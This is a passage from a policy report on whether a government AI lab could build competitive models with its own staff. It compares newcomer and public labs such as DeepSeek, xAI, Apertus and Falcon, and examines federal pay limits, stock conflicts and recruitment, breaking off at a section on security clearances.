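Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven others, most of whom had worked at DeepMind, Google or OpenAI. By 2025 it had well over a thousand staff, including many who labelled data. It also bought far more computing power than DeepSeek could, opening a data centre with 100,000 chips in Memphis in 2024 and doubling it within months. In July 2025, 28 months after xAI's founding, its Grok 4 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, though OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook it in August.

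The company did not stay there. Half of the twelve founders had left by February 2026. When Artificial Analysis announced the revised index that October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google was sixth, with a score of 50. Even with its experienced founders, xAI used the incumbents' products. According to jhallard, its staff wrote code with Claude until Anthropic cut off their access.

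Meta began a recruiting drive in the summer of 2025, after its Llama models had fallen behind. It hired a few dozen leading researchers, many from OpenAI and DeepMind, and put them into a new division of about 3,000 people. The unfavourable verdict on Meta from jhallard dates from early 2026, before the division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April. 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index* that by September the fourth version was third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind two Claude models. In October a successor, Muse Wonder Full, came within two points of the leader, according to *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026).

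So Meta's hiring worked, though it took over a year and the result looks less impressive on newer tests. The ordinary version of Muse Wonder scores 44 on the revised index (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026), 14 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, the leader in October. Meta also had advantages that no new public lab would have. It already employed thousands of engineers, had trained several generations of large models, and spent about $72 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres.

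### How long it takes, and who has led

The table compares the four cases. The scores come from the revised index in October and November 2026, when Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

| Team | Where the staff came from | Size | Time to a competitive model | Computing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Mainly recent graduates and early-career researchers in China | About 150 researchers and engineers on V3 | 17 months | 2.8 million chip-hours for V3 | 32 |
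| Moonshot | Mainly Chinese universities; founder once at Google Brain | About 300 employees | 28 months | Similar to V3 for Kimi K2 (estimate) | 46 |
| xAI | Founders mostly from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI | 12 at first, later over 1,000 | 28 months, to first place | 100,000 chips, then 200,000 | Not reported; outside the top six |
| Meta's new division | Recruits from incumbents, plus existing staff | A few dozen recruits among about 3,000 | About 14 months, to third place | Part of $72 billion in capital spending | 44 |

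These times are not strictly comparable, since "competitive" means first place for xAI and something less for the Chinese companies. They still suggest that a well-funded new team needs roughly one and a half to two and a half years to get within a few months of the best public models. The table omits the many companies that tried to build frontier models and never came close, so the typical newcomer probably takes longer. Money alone does not guarantee a quick result. On Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out in December 2026.

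DeepSeek has not stayed close to the leader. It had more authors in 2026 than when it released R1, yet its best score on the revised index was 26 points below the leader's. Open models as a group have kept up better, with an average lag of four months since January 2026, according to the research institute Epoch AI. All these figures compare released models, and the incumbents have stronger unreleased ones, so the real gap in ability is larger.

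Lack of skill is only one possible reason for the gap. The incumbents learn from hundreds of millions of users, whose corrections and complaints become training data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed labs could pull ahead through reinforcement learning on user feedback, and treats the long-term contest as more about economics than ability. A public lab without a popular product would also lack this feedback, even if it hired the best researchers. The Chinese companies have also had to work around American export controls on advanced chips, which an American lab would not face.

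Newcomers have led the field, but so far only when experienced people founded them. A group of senior staff left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021, and xAI was in first place for a few weeks in 2025. No team that learned mainly on its own has led. This is weak evidence that such a team can't, because there have been only a few and the best ones were all short of chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot are encouraging examples for a government that could accept being several months behind. A government that wanted to be first would have good reason to look for experienced people, though perhaps not very many, since xAI started with twelve.

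## What have public AI labs built with their own staff?

Governments have paid for language models too, and their laboratories are more direct evidence of what a public employer can do than DeepSeek and the other newcomers that got close to the frontier, which are private companies. The main cases are in Switzerland, Abu Dhabi and China. Britain's AI Security Institute is not one of them because it tests models and does not build frontier ones. No public lab has had the world's best model, but all of them had less computing power than the leaders, and some were not trying to compete.

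### Who the builders were

Apertus, which Switzerland released in September 2025, is the clearest case of a model built by public employees. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists 102 people who worked on the model: a core team of 17, another 70 contributors, 12 advisers and three leaders. The only private firm on the list is a law firm. The whole core team belonged to the country's two federal institutes of technology, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, and more than a dozen of the contributors worked at the national supercomputing centre, which ETH runs. Both institutes are public universities with published pay scales, and many of the builders were doctoral students.

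Apertus therefore had no operator contract with an incumbent and, as far as the list of current employers shows, no borrowed staff. It does not quite meet the test of having no former employees of incumbents. One adviser, Caglar Gulcehre, had been a research scientist at DeepMind, and one of the leaders, Imanol Schlag, co-wrote Google's 2022 paper on Minerva, a model for mathematics. The list would also miss other people's earlier jobs and internships. Still, the team was very different from one trained by an incumbent.

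Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. Although the institute recruits internationally and the United Arab Emirates does not tax salaries, it did not build Falcon with its own staff alone. Five of the nine people who signed the team's paper on the web pages it had collected for training worked for LightOn, a Paris start-up that was never an incumbent.

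The emirate also funds a graduate university, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which released the model K2-V2 (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2) in December 2025. The university's president, Eric Xing, came from Carnegie Mellon University and had founded the AI company Petuum. Its Institute of Foundation Models has offices in Silicon Valley and Paris, so it can hire people who would not move to the Gulf.

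China's two best-known public labs are the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2018, and Shanghai AI Laboratory, founded in 2020. Both are what Chinese officials call new-type research institutions, which have government backing but more freedom over hiring and pay than an ordinary state institute. The Beijing academy drew heavily on university researchers. The Shanghai lab's first director, Tang Xiaoou, had founded SenseTime, a computer vision company.

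An earlier project had almost no staff of its own. In 2022 Hugging Face coordinated more than a thousand volunteer researchers who produced BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on a French public supercomputer. BLOOM showed that people outside the leading companies could finish a large training run, but a government could hardly run a permanent laboratory with volunteers.

### How far behind the best models they were

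No single test works well for comparing models released between 2022 and 2025, because newer models get nearly all of the older questions right. The table instead estimates how long a model of roughly the same standard had already been available when each public model came out. The operation counts come from the usual rule of thumb, except for Apertus, whose team published its own estimate.

| Model | Release | Builders | Training operations | Lag at release |
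|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | Volunteers, with Hugging Face | 3.9 × 10²³ | Over two years |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | Technology Innovation Institute and LightOn | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | About 10 months |
| Intern-S1 | Summer 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 8.4 × 10²³, added to a model from Alibaba | A few months, on its team's own tests |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | EPFL, ETH Zurich and partners | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | About two years |
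| K2-V2 | December 2025 | MBZUAI | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | One to two years |

These lags are rough estimates. BLOOM's is based on a 2022 Stanford comparison that scored it below the original GPT-3, from 2020. The Abu Dhabi team's paper, *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), ranked Falcon 180B among the three best models in the world, with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-Large. That was generous, since it excluded Anthropic's Claude 2 from the top three. Most people who tested Falcon put it between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT when it launched in November 2022.

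Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at launch, according to Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses the model extensively (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, was more optimistic in an interview with the Swiss software company ti&m, though he was describing fully open models in general, which publish their training data as well as their weights. He said they were a few months behind models that publish only their weights, which were a few months behind the commercial leaders. In the team's own results, Apertus is well behind other models of its size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. It does much better in translation, and Artificialy often prefers it for Switzerland's national languages.

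*K2-V2* (2025) reports that its model outperforms Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and approaches Qwen3-235B. Alibaba had released those two models 15 and 8 months earlier, and neither was the best available when it was released.

A finished model falls further behind every month, so it matters whether the labs kept going. The Technology Innovation Institute turned to smaller models, and the Falcons it released in 2024 and 2025 had at most 34 billion parameters. Its 180-billion-parameter model is now about four years behind. In July 2026 the Swiss released Apertus 1.5, an update to their first model that understands images and reasons better. Binaghi, Magnolfi's colleague, told Ibrahim that it still trails other open-weight models at multi-step tasks. A successor built from scratch should follow around the end of 2026 or in 2027.

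### Was it the computing, the data, the mission or the people?

A shortage of computing doesn't explain everything, because labs that use similar amounts get different results. Apertus took about twice as many operations to train as DeepSeek's V3, which had come out nine months earlier and was far stronger.

The Swiss engineers seem to have used their chips well. With 4,096 of them running, each processed 723 tokens a second, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations. DeepSeek's published chip-hours imply roughly the same speed, although its model was harder to divide between chips. The Swiss public team learned to manage a big cluster largely on the job. A fault in the chips' driver software slowed some processors unpredictably, another in the operating system crashed whole machines, and mismatched versions of the communication software caused further delays. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe how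 supercomputing staff and suppliers tracked these problems down.

DeepSeek got more from each operation. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, so it can hold more knowledge without needing more computation to train. Apertus uses all 70 billion of its parameters on every token. The larger difference may be in post-training. DeepSeek published its method for teaching a model to reason by reinforcement learning in January 2025, but when Apertus came out eight months later, its team still listed reinforcement learning with automatic checks as future work. Apertus's public mission didn't require either choice, and Jaggi has since said that the next base model will be a mixture of experts.

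Other choices did follow from the mission. The team left out web pages whose owners had asked AI developers not to use them, even when it already had older copies. It also trained on more than 1,800 languages, and about 40% of the text was not in English. Excluding the pages probably hurt performance less than one might expect. In a companion study, Fan and colleagues trained small models with and without them and found almost no difference in general knowledge, but some loss in specialised fields such as biomedicine. Training on so many languages may have hurt test scores more, because most tests of programming and reasoning don't measure ability in languages such as Romansh. BLOOM fits this pattern, since it used slightly more computing than GPT-3 but divided it among 46 languages.

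K2-V2 is a closer comparison. It has as many parameters as Apertus and a similar 80-layer design, and it was trained with three-quarters as much computing. Its builders concentrated on English and Arabic, and added worked examples of reasoning before post-training. They call it the strongest fully open model. They had already released a 65-billion-parameter model in 2024, whereas Apertus was the Swiss team's first large model. Data and experience could both explain K2-V2's advantage, and this comparison cannot separate their effects.

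EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) quotes Schlag as saying that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". A team that could not compete would have an obvious reason to say this, but the Swiss team also acted on it by accepting restrictions that a team trying to win would have dropped.

Computing still matters in two ways. A run with a trillion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens would take 18 times as many operations as Apertus did, and the Swiss didn't have enough chips for that, however skilled they were. The figures for finished runs also leave out the earlier experiments, which probably cost DeepSeek far more than V3's final run. Even talented researchers will make worse choices if they can test fewer ideas. The Apertus team shared a public machine with other scientists, and Ibrahim reports that the size of the team's share is controversial.

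Most likely, a lack of computing power kept these labs from the frontier, and differences in aims and research judgement determined which of them used their computing power well. Public labs have found or trained people who can run a large cluster. They have demonstrated less skill in reinforcement learning and in choosing model designs, which also seem to be the scarcest skills elsewhere.

### Starting from a company's model

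Shanghai AI Laboratory got closer to the frontier by building on a company's model. It had trained its own models in 2023, but for *Intern-S1* (2025) its researchers took Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, whose weights are public, and trained it on another 5 trillion tokens, half of them scientific. This took less than a fifth of the computing that Alibaba had used to train Qwen3. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on more than a thousand kinds of task. The team reports that the result was competitive with OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in general reasoning, and better at some specialised jobs, such as planning how to synthesise a molecule.

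For *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), the laboratory expanded this model to a trillion parameters and trained it on 6 trillion more tokens. The expansion required expertise, because the method of copying the old parameters into the new ones mattered. In a trial on a smaller model, one method worked slightly better than leaving the model alone, while another lowered its score by more than 20 points. The laboratory's staff can do advanced post-training and run reinforcement learning on a very large model. But it is hard to tell from the results whether they could have built an equally good base model themselves, since Alibaba's engineers had already done that part.

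An American lab that took the same shortcut would avoid using the existing companies' staff and products. But the best models with public weights are Chinese, which may rule them out for secret work.

### Did the staff stay?

Public labs have lost some of their most important people to start-ups. The Beijing academy attracted worldwide attention in June 2021 with Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Few outsiders could test it, and the parameter count makes it look more impressive than it was, because the model used only a small part of its parameters at a time. Its builders went on to more impressive work at start-ups. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who led the project, was also a founder of Zhipu, which became one of China's leading AI companies. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, also worked on the model, as did Liu Zhiyuan, another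 Tsinghua academic, who co-founded ModelBest.

The academy relied on professors who kept their university posts, and Zhipu already existed when Wu Dao began, so not all of these should be counted as resignations. The academy had brought together people who were free to work elsewhere, and companies gave them more computing power and a share of the profits.

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi lost much of the team that had built Falcon, its nearly competitive model. Three of the LightOn engineers who had worked on Falcon, Julien Launay, Baptiste Pannier and Daniel Hesslow, founded a company called Adaptive ML in 2023. Guilherme Penedo, who was first author on the paper about Falcon's data, went to Hugging Face and built another widely used collection of web text. The institute's later models were much smaller.

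These are well-known individuals, so their moves are not evidence of how many ordinary staff left. But if the scarcity argument is correct and a few people make the most important decisions, a handful of departures matters a great deal. The same cases are evidence against the idea that only an existing AI company can teach the skill, because Tang and Yang both had practice at a public lab before their companies built some of China's best models.

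### What the American laboratories do themselves

The Energy Department's laboratories have enough computing power for a much larger project than Apertus. Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, which a University of Chicago company runs for the government, houses Aurora, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Aurora has nearly 64,000 graphics processors, according to *AERIS* (2025), a paper on a weather-forecasting model that Argonne researchers trained on the machine.

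Argonne has tried to build its own general language model, AuroraGPT. When the work began, TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* reported a plan for a trillion parameters. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's project page, *AuroraGPT*, describes a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens. Training at that scale takes about 8 × 10²² operations, an eightieth of what Apertus took. If every processor in Aurora ran at a third of its peak speed, the machine could finish that training in under three hours and repeat the Apertus run in about eight days.

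Scientists from many fields compete for time on Aurora, so no team gets the whole machine, and the early AuroraGPT runs used only 256 nodes. Aurora's processors come from Intel, while most AI software is written for Nvidia's, so the team had to adapt its tools. The team was not large, either. Slides by Argonne's Thakur list 16 leaders, several of them senior computer scientists with other duties. The page calls AuroraGPT a pilot project, and it does not meet Lockwood's challenge to train a trillion-parameter model to completion.

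Aurora can handle models much larger than the 7-billion-parameter AuroraGPT, so the hardware was not what limited AuroraGPT's size. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) reports scaling up to a model with 220 billion parameters on about 6,100 of the machine's processors, with only around 10% lower efficiency than on a much smaller group. The team thanks Argonne for access, so it presumably came from outside the lab.

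Under the Genesis Mission, the U.S. Department of Energy has left the main training work for its first general model for science, Genesis-Science-1, to Arcee AI, an American start-up. The model was in development in the summer of 2026. Arcee AI says in *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* that it will find the computing, prepare the data and carry out both pre-training and post-training. The national laboratories will supply scientific material, define realistic research tasks, design tests and judge the results. In August the department also invited other organisations to provide base models that its researchers could adapt (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026).

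The existing AI companies contribute finished products. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the mission's consortium $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, $200 million of it from OpenAI. At Los Alamos, staff run OpenAI's reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer for national security research, under an agreement from January 2025. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains that the laboratories offer decades of scientific data in return, along with simulations that can produce data nobody else has. Los Alamos can run the models and provide the data and simulations without employing anyone who knows how to train such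 a model.

This division of work reflects what the laboratories are already good at. Their staff run huge computers, build specialised models such as AERIS, and can tell whether a scientific answer is right. They have not shown that they can train a competitive general model, and they lose a chance to learn by handing that job to a supplier. Using a supplier does not prove that they could never do it, because the department wanted a model quickly. Its first deadlines for outside contributions left only a few weeks to deliver the data.

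It also wanted more control than a subscription would give. Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that laboratories may need to keep one version of a model for years and run it on their own machines, which they can do if they hold the weights. The supplier it chose, Arcee, is not an incumbent. Arcee had about 30 employees when it released Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model, in January 2026.

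## Could a public lab pay enough to recruit?

A public lab that trained its own model instead of relying on a supplier such as Arcee would have to compete with the incumbents for staff. Lockwood, the supercomputing specialist, thought more money would not be enough to recruit them. His claim is easier to judge after working out how much the government would have to pay and whether the law would allow it.

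### What the companies pay

The best single figure on pay comes from Anthropic's prospectus. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports that staff cost the company $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.28 million a year. This average includes sales staff and lawyers. Much of the cost is presumably stock, so employees may end up with much more or less than the accounts show.

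Figures for particular jobs are rougher. Pin, which sells recruiting software, cites pay data from the website Levels.fyi. In May 2026, a software engineer at OpenAI's fifth level received about $1.15 million a year, including $336,000 in salary, with most of the rest in stock. The median at Anthropic was $600,000, less than half the average in the prospectus. Very large stock grants to some employees could explain the gap by raising the average, but the website's data may also be out of date.

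New graduates earn less, but still far more than civil servants. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* estimates that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the pay limit for nearly all federal workers, and senior researchers at least five times that limit. At the 2026 limit of $197,200, that would be about $390,000 for new PhDs and about $990,000 or more for senior researchers.

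A few people earn much more. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* gives rough estimates of pay, from about $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for a star. During its 2025 recruiting drive, Meta offered some researchers at rival labs up to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. No public lab could match those offers, but money did not always keep people at Meta. Kabir mentions a recruit who left after a year despite a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

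### What the law lets a public employer pay

Most federal professionals are paid on the General Schedule, a scale with 15 grades of ten steps each. In the 2026 San Francisco table from OPM, the government's personnel office, the top grade starts at $184,950 and reaches the $197,200 limit at the third step, so the remaining seven steps pay the same amount. The limit is set by statute, so an agency cannot exceed it on this scale even if it has the money. The limit may not rise soon, since My Federal Retirement (2026) reports that President Trump's pay plan for 2027 has no increase for most civilian staff.

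Congress has made an exception, called critical position pay, for posts that need an extremely high level of expertise. OPM's director made it easier to use in August. According to *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority* (Kupor, 2026), agencies can now request up to $253,100 without showing exceptional circumstances, and the director can approve higher rates after consulting the White House budget office. Previously, the president had to approve higher rates case by case.

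The number of posts is a tighter limit. The law allows 800 across the whole government, and in May the president approved up to 400 for people who run investment programmes related to national security, at salaries of up to $400,000. An AI lab that wanted 300 would need three-quarters of the other 400. Each agency must also pay the salaries from its own budget. Kupor acknowledges that agencies have used this authority sparingly, and blames the old rules.

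A contractor that runs a laboratory has much more freedom over pay. Federal law doesn't limit what it pays its staff, only how much of each person's pay it can charge to the government. Congress set this cap at $487,000 in 2013, about half of what an older formula then allowed, and it rises each year with average compensation. The White House's *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014* (2024) puts it at $671,000 for 2025 and applies it to every contractor employee, not just executives. Shire and Buchanan (2026) calculate in *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026* that the same formula gives $695,000 for 2026. Bonuses and deferred pay count towards the cap.

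This law already has an exception that a frontier lab could use. The head of an agency can raise the ceiling for scientists, engineers and other specialists if the agency would otherwise lose access to skills it needs. The exceptions must be "narrowly targeted", and the budget office has to report them to Congress. Thirty research leaders would probably qualify more easily than a staff of 300.

Contractor-run laboratories usually pay far less than the ceiling. Advertised salaries for experienced computer scientists at the national laboratories mostly fall between about $120,000 and $250,000. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC with about 700 staff and an annual budget of $130 million. That is $186,000 per employee to cover computers and buildings as well as pay. These laboratories could more than double their best people's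 pay before reaching the ceiling. Their budgets stop them, as do auditors, who can question whether a salary is reasonable even when it is under the ceiling.

Congress can also exempt a public body from the normal pay system altogether. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that sells electricity, has paid its chief executive around $10 million a year. It can do this because its founding law grants this exemption and electricity sales, not taxes, cover the cost.

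### The bill for 300 people

Suppose a public lab employs 300 technical staff, about twice as many as the researchers and engineers credited on DeepSeek's V3. The table shows the annual cost if everyone earned the same amount.

| Pay level | Per person | 300 people |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the ordinary federal scale | $197,200 | $59 million |
| Critical position pay, standard maximum | $253,100 | $76 million |
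| Critical position pay, national security investment posts | $400,000 | $120 million |
| Contractor pay ceiling, 2026 | $695,000 | $209 million |
| OpenAI engineer, fifth level | $1.15 million | $345 million |
| Anthropic, average cost per employee | $1.28 million | $385 million |

For comparison, training a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 chips for about 70 days would take some 83 million chip-hours. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour for V3. At that price, the run would cost about $170 million. Anthropic seems to pay more. PitchBook (2026) reports that one Anthropic contract costs $1.25 billion a month for more than 220,000 chips, or up to $5,700 per chip per month. At that rate, the run would cost about $650 million. This estimate may be too high, because the contract probably covers newer chips than DeepSeek's, which would finish the run sooner.

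The lab would also need chips for experiments and post-training during the rest of the year. Renting 50,000 chips for 12 months would cost $0.9 billion to $3.4 billion at these two rates. Paying all 300 people Anthropic's average instead of the contractor ceiling would add $176 million, or 5% to 20% of the computing bill.

A government that could afford the chips could therefore afford most of the staff. Low salaries might even cost more than they saved, since a few engineers who kept inefficient software from doubling the cost of the training run would save the lab at least $170 million.

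If the lab had to hire stars, thirty of them at $30 million each would cost $900 million a year, slightly more than the lower estimate for the chips. Money would then be a serious obstacle, though the lab could avoid it by recruiting experienced people who are not the subject of a bidding war.

Pay limits are the main obstacle for a lab staffed by civil servants, because the ordinary pay scale is too low to match even a new PhD's pay. The pay ceiling for a contractor-run lab is high enough for new PhDs and the median engineer at Anthropic, but too low for senior researchers unless the agency makes exceptions or the operator covers the difference. A university could hardly find the $176 million a year needed to cover it, but a philanthropist might. A federal agency could not rely on a philanthropist in this way, because a criminal law generally forbids anyone else to supplement a federal employee's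 salary.

Politics may matter more than either the law or the budget. The president earns $400,000 a year, and most members of Congress earn $174,000. An agency head who let a contractor charge $1.2 million a year for an engineer would be using a power that Congress granted, but would still have to defend the decision to Congress.

### Shares, and what Anthropic's flotation changed

Much of the incumbents' pay is in stock, which could create conflicts of interest for recruits who keep it. A criminal law bars federal employees from taking part in a particular decision that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of a spouse or minor child. A recruit from Anthropic who kept a large holding could not help the lab choose between Claude and a competing product, or test Claude for the government. The exemption for small holdings, usually up to $15,000 in shares of a listed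 company that is a party to the matter, would not cover someone with millions.

Such a recruit can sell the shares, stay out of decisions that affect them, or ask for a waiver. If the ethics office requires a sale, the recruit can usually get a certificate that defers capital gains tax, provided the proceeds go into government bonds or diversified funds. Staying out of decisions would be easier for an engineer who keeps the chips running than for a research director, who might have to miss many important meetings.

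This law does not cover a contractor's employees, but an FFRDC's operator would probably still ask at least its senior staff to sell, because of the rule against organisational conflicts of interest.

Until Anthropic went public in November 2026, its employees could sell their stock mainly when the company organised a sale. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 earnings. For a while, a recruit might still have to keep more than half of their stock, and would have to stand aside from some decisions or get a waiver.

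The same article estimates that the employees' stock was worth $232 billion at the offer price of $83, or about $44 million each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) breaks the total into nearly 1.8 billion shares under options and just over 1 billion restricted stock units, which are promises of shares at a later date. These are gross values, since employees must pay to exercise their options and will owe tax. Holdings also vary widely. Fore cites a CNBC report that at least 400 early hires would have $100 million or more.

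The IPO makes a government salary easier to accept for people who have been at Anthropic for years. An employee with an average, fully vested holding could sell 45% of it for about $20 million before tax. That is a hundred years' pay at the top of the ordinary federal scale, so the salary would hardly matter.

Newer employees are in the opposite position, because technology companies typically release stock grants over about four years and someone who leaves early loses the rest. Most of Anthropic's staff joined within the last two years, so many of them would give up most of their grant, and since the flotation they can see how much it is worth. A public lab would therefore have a better chance of recruiting the early hires, who also have the most experience of building frontier models.

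The government has found a partial way around this problem. OPM's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026) describes an arrangement in which people take leave from a company, become full-time federal employees, and keep their deferred compensation, which means they lose much less by joining. But they also keep a financial interest in the company and can expect to return to it, so a lab staffed this way would fail the test of *no borrowed staff*.

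### What happened when governments recruited

The most successful example is Britain's AI Security Institute, which began as a government AI taskforce. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth took charge of the new taskforce in June 2023, its department had one full-time frontier AI researcher. Within about two years, the institute had more than 100 technical staff. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI, and Christopher Summerfield, a research director, had been at DeepMind.

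The institute pays well by British civil service standards but poorly compared with AI companies. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered researchers and engineers between £65,000 and £145,000, plus a generous pension. The top of that range is about $190,000, a sixth of what the OpenAI engineer in the table receives. Experienced people have evidently taken very large pay cuts to work there. It is harder to tell how long they stay, because the institute has published more about its hires than about its departures, and some senior academics kept their university posts.

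The institute's work also has attractions that a lab building models might not have. Companies give it access to models before release, and a small team there can influence how several companies handle a risk. People willing to take a pay cut for that work might not take one to build a competing model.

The American equivalent, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a harder start. In 2024 Congress gave it up to $10 million, enough to employ fewer than eight people at Anthropic's current average pay. It still hired Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment work, as head of AI safety. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. The Federation of American Scientists says federal hiring and funding rules slow the center's recruitment and make its pay less competitive. But its first-year budget would have kept it small whatever the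 rules.

The US Tech Force has hired more people, though for different work. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Partners With AI Firms to Build Tech Talent Pipeline* (2025) reported that the Trump administration launched it in December 2025 to recruit 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, in a year when the government had shed more than 300,000 jobs. More than a dozen companies, including Palantir and xAI, joined as partners. 3L3C's *Federal Tech Force*, a post on a vendor's blog, put the expected pay at $150,000 to $200,000 for a two-year term.

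About 200 people had joined the Tech Force by early June 2026, when OPM reported the first recruit to come directly from a partner company. By 17 November the total was about 500 (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). So the government filled half the places in eleven months at salaries that ordinary rules allow. This is good evidence that a public lab could recruit software and data engineers. The Tech Force exists to modernise agencies' systems and did not look for people who can lead a training run, so its hiring is weak evidence of whether a public lab could recruit them.

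A 2026 presidential memorandum took another approach and ordered the creation of an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. *America's military is racing to integrate AI*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, interprets the reserve as a way to bring in extra people quickly when the government needs them. *Will Trump's AI talent reserve succeed where the last one stalled?*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, points out that an earlier attempt achieved little. Even if the new reserve works, people with other jobs could advise a lab or help in an emergency, but training a frontier model takes months of full-time work.

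Meanwhile, the companies recruit from the government. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* investigation, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and made a veteran of nearly 24 years at the FBI its head of corporate security. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff for risks. These people do not build models, but a public lab would need the same skills to guard its parameters, so it would face competition even for specialists the government trained.

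### Reasons to come for less

Sitaraman and Pascal expected a public mission to make experts more affordable, while Lockwood thought no experts would accept less pay for one. Irving, Leung and Christiano show that some will. But even an organization with a strong mission may have to pay well. *The New York Times* reported from tax filings that OpenAI, then a non-profit, paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016. He had turned down even more elsewhere. OpenAI's mission let it pay him less than the market rate, but his pay was still far above any federal scale.

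The freedom to publish could also attract researchers. The Federation of American Scientists reports that many leading researchers in industry have looked for university posts, despite drastically lower salaries, because companies restrict what they can work on and reveal. A public lab could offer the same freedom with far more computing power than a university has. But if its main work were secret, it could not offer that freedom, and staff might have to wait months for a security clearance before starting.

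Computing power might be the strongest attraction. A lab with 50,000 chips and 300 technical staff would have about 170 chips per person and no customers to serve. The existing companies have far more in total. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. But much of that will go to serving customers, and an ambitious researcher may care more about how many experiments they can run than about the size of the company's data centres.

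However, someone who left an incumbent would lose access to its unreleased models. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Bharat Chandar and Frazier (2026) note that insiders have models months ahead of anything public. They cite an OpenAI report that AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days' work for every day its median researcher works. A researcher used to that might find a public lab frustratingly slow, at least until it had a comparable model of its own. Chandar and Frazier stayed at their universities, partly to keep expertise outside the companies.

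In the autumn of 2026 some employees left AI companies for reasons other than pay. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

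Many of the people who take that advice object to the race itself. If the government built a lab to beat China to AGI, they would have the same reason to refuse to join as they had to leave their old jobs. A lab that worked mainly on making powerful models safe would appeal to them more, but it would have to compete for them with other organizations, including LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025. Safety researchers also don't necessarily know how to run a large pre-training job. If the wave of resignations helps a public lab, it will probably help first with alignment and evaluation, where governments have already recruited fairly well.

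The employer's reputation matters too. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. Researchers who sided with Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon would be reluctant to work for a lab under the Defense Department. They might be more willing to work for one that a university ran for the Energy Department, with published limits on how the government could use its models.

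A mission and a salary of $695,000 might well attract 30 experienced people from a pool of several thousand, but probably not from a pool of 100.

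## Could the staff get security clearances?

Recruits who accept the pay might still wait months for a security clearance before they could start secret work, and some could never get one. The government grants clearances, which allow people to see classified information, after investigating their backgrounds. How much clearances would slow a public lab depends on how much of its work is secret.

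### How the process works

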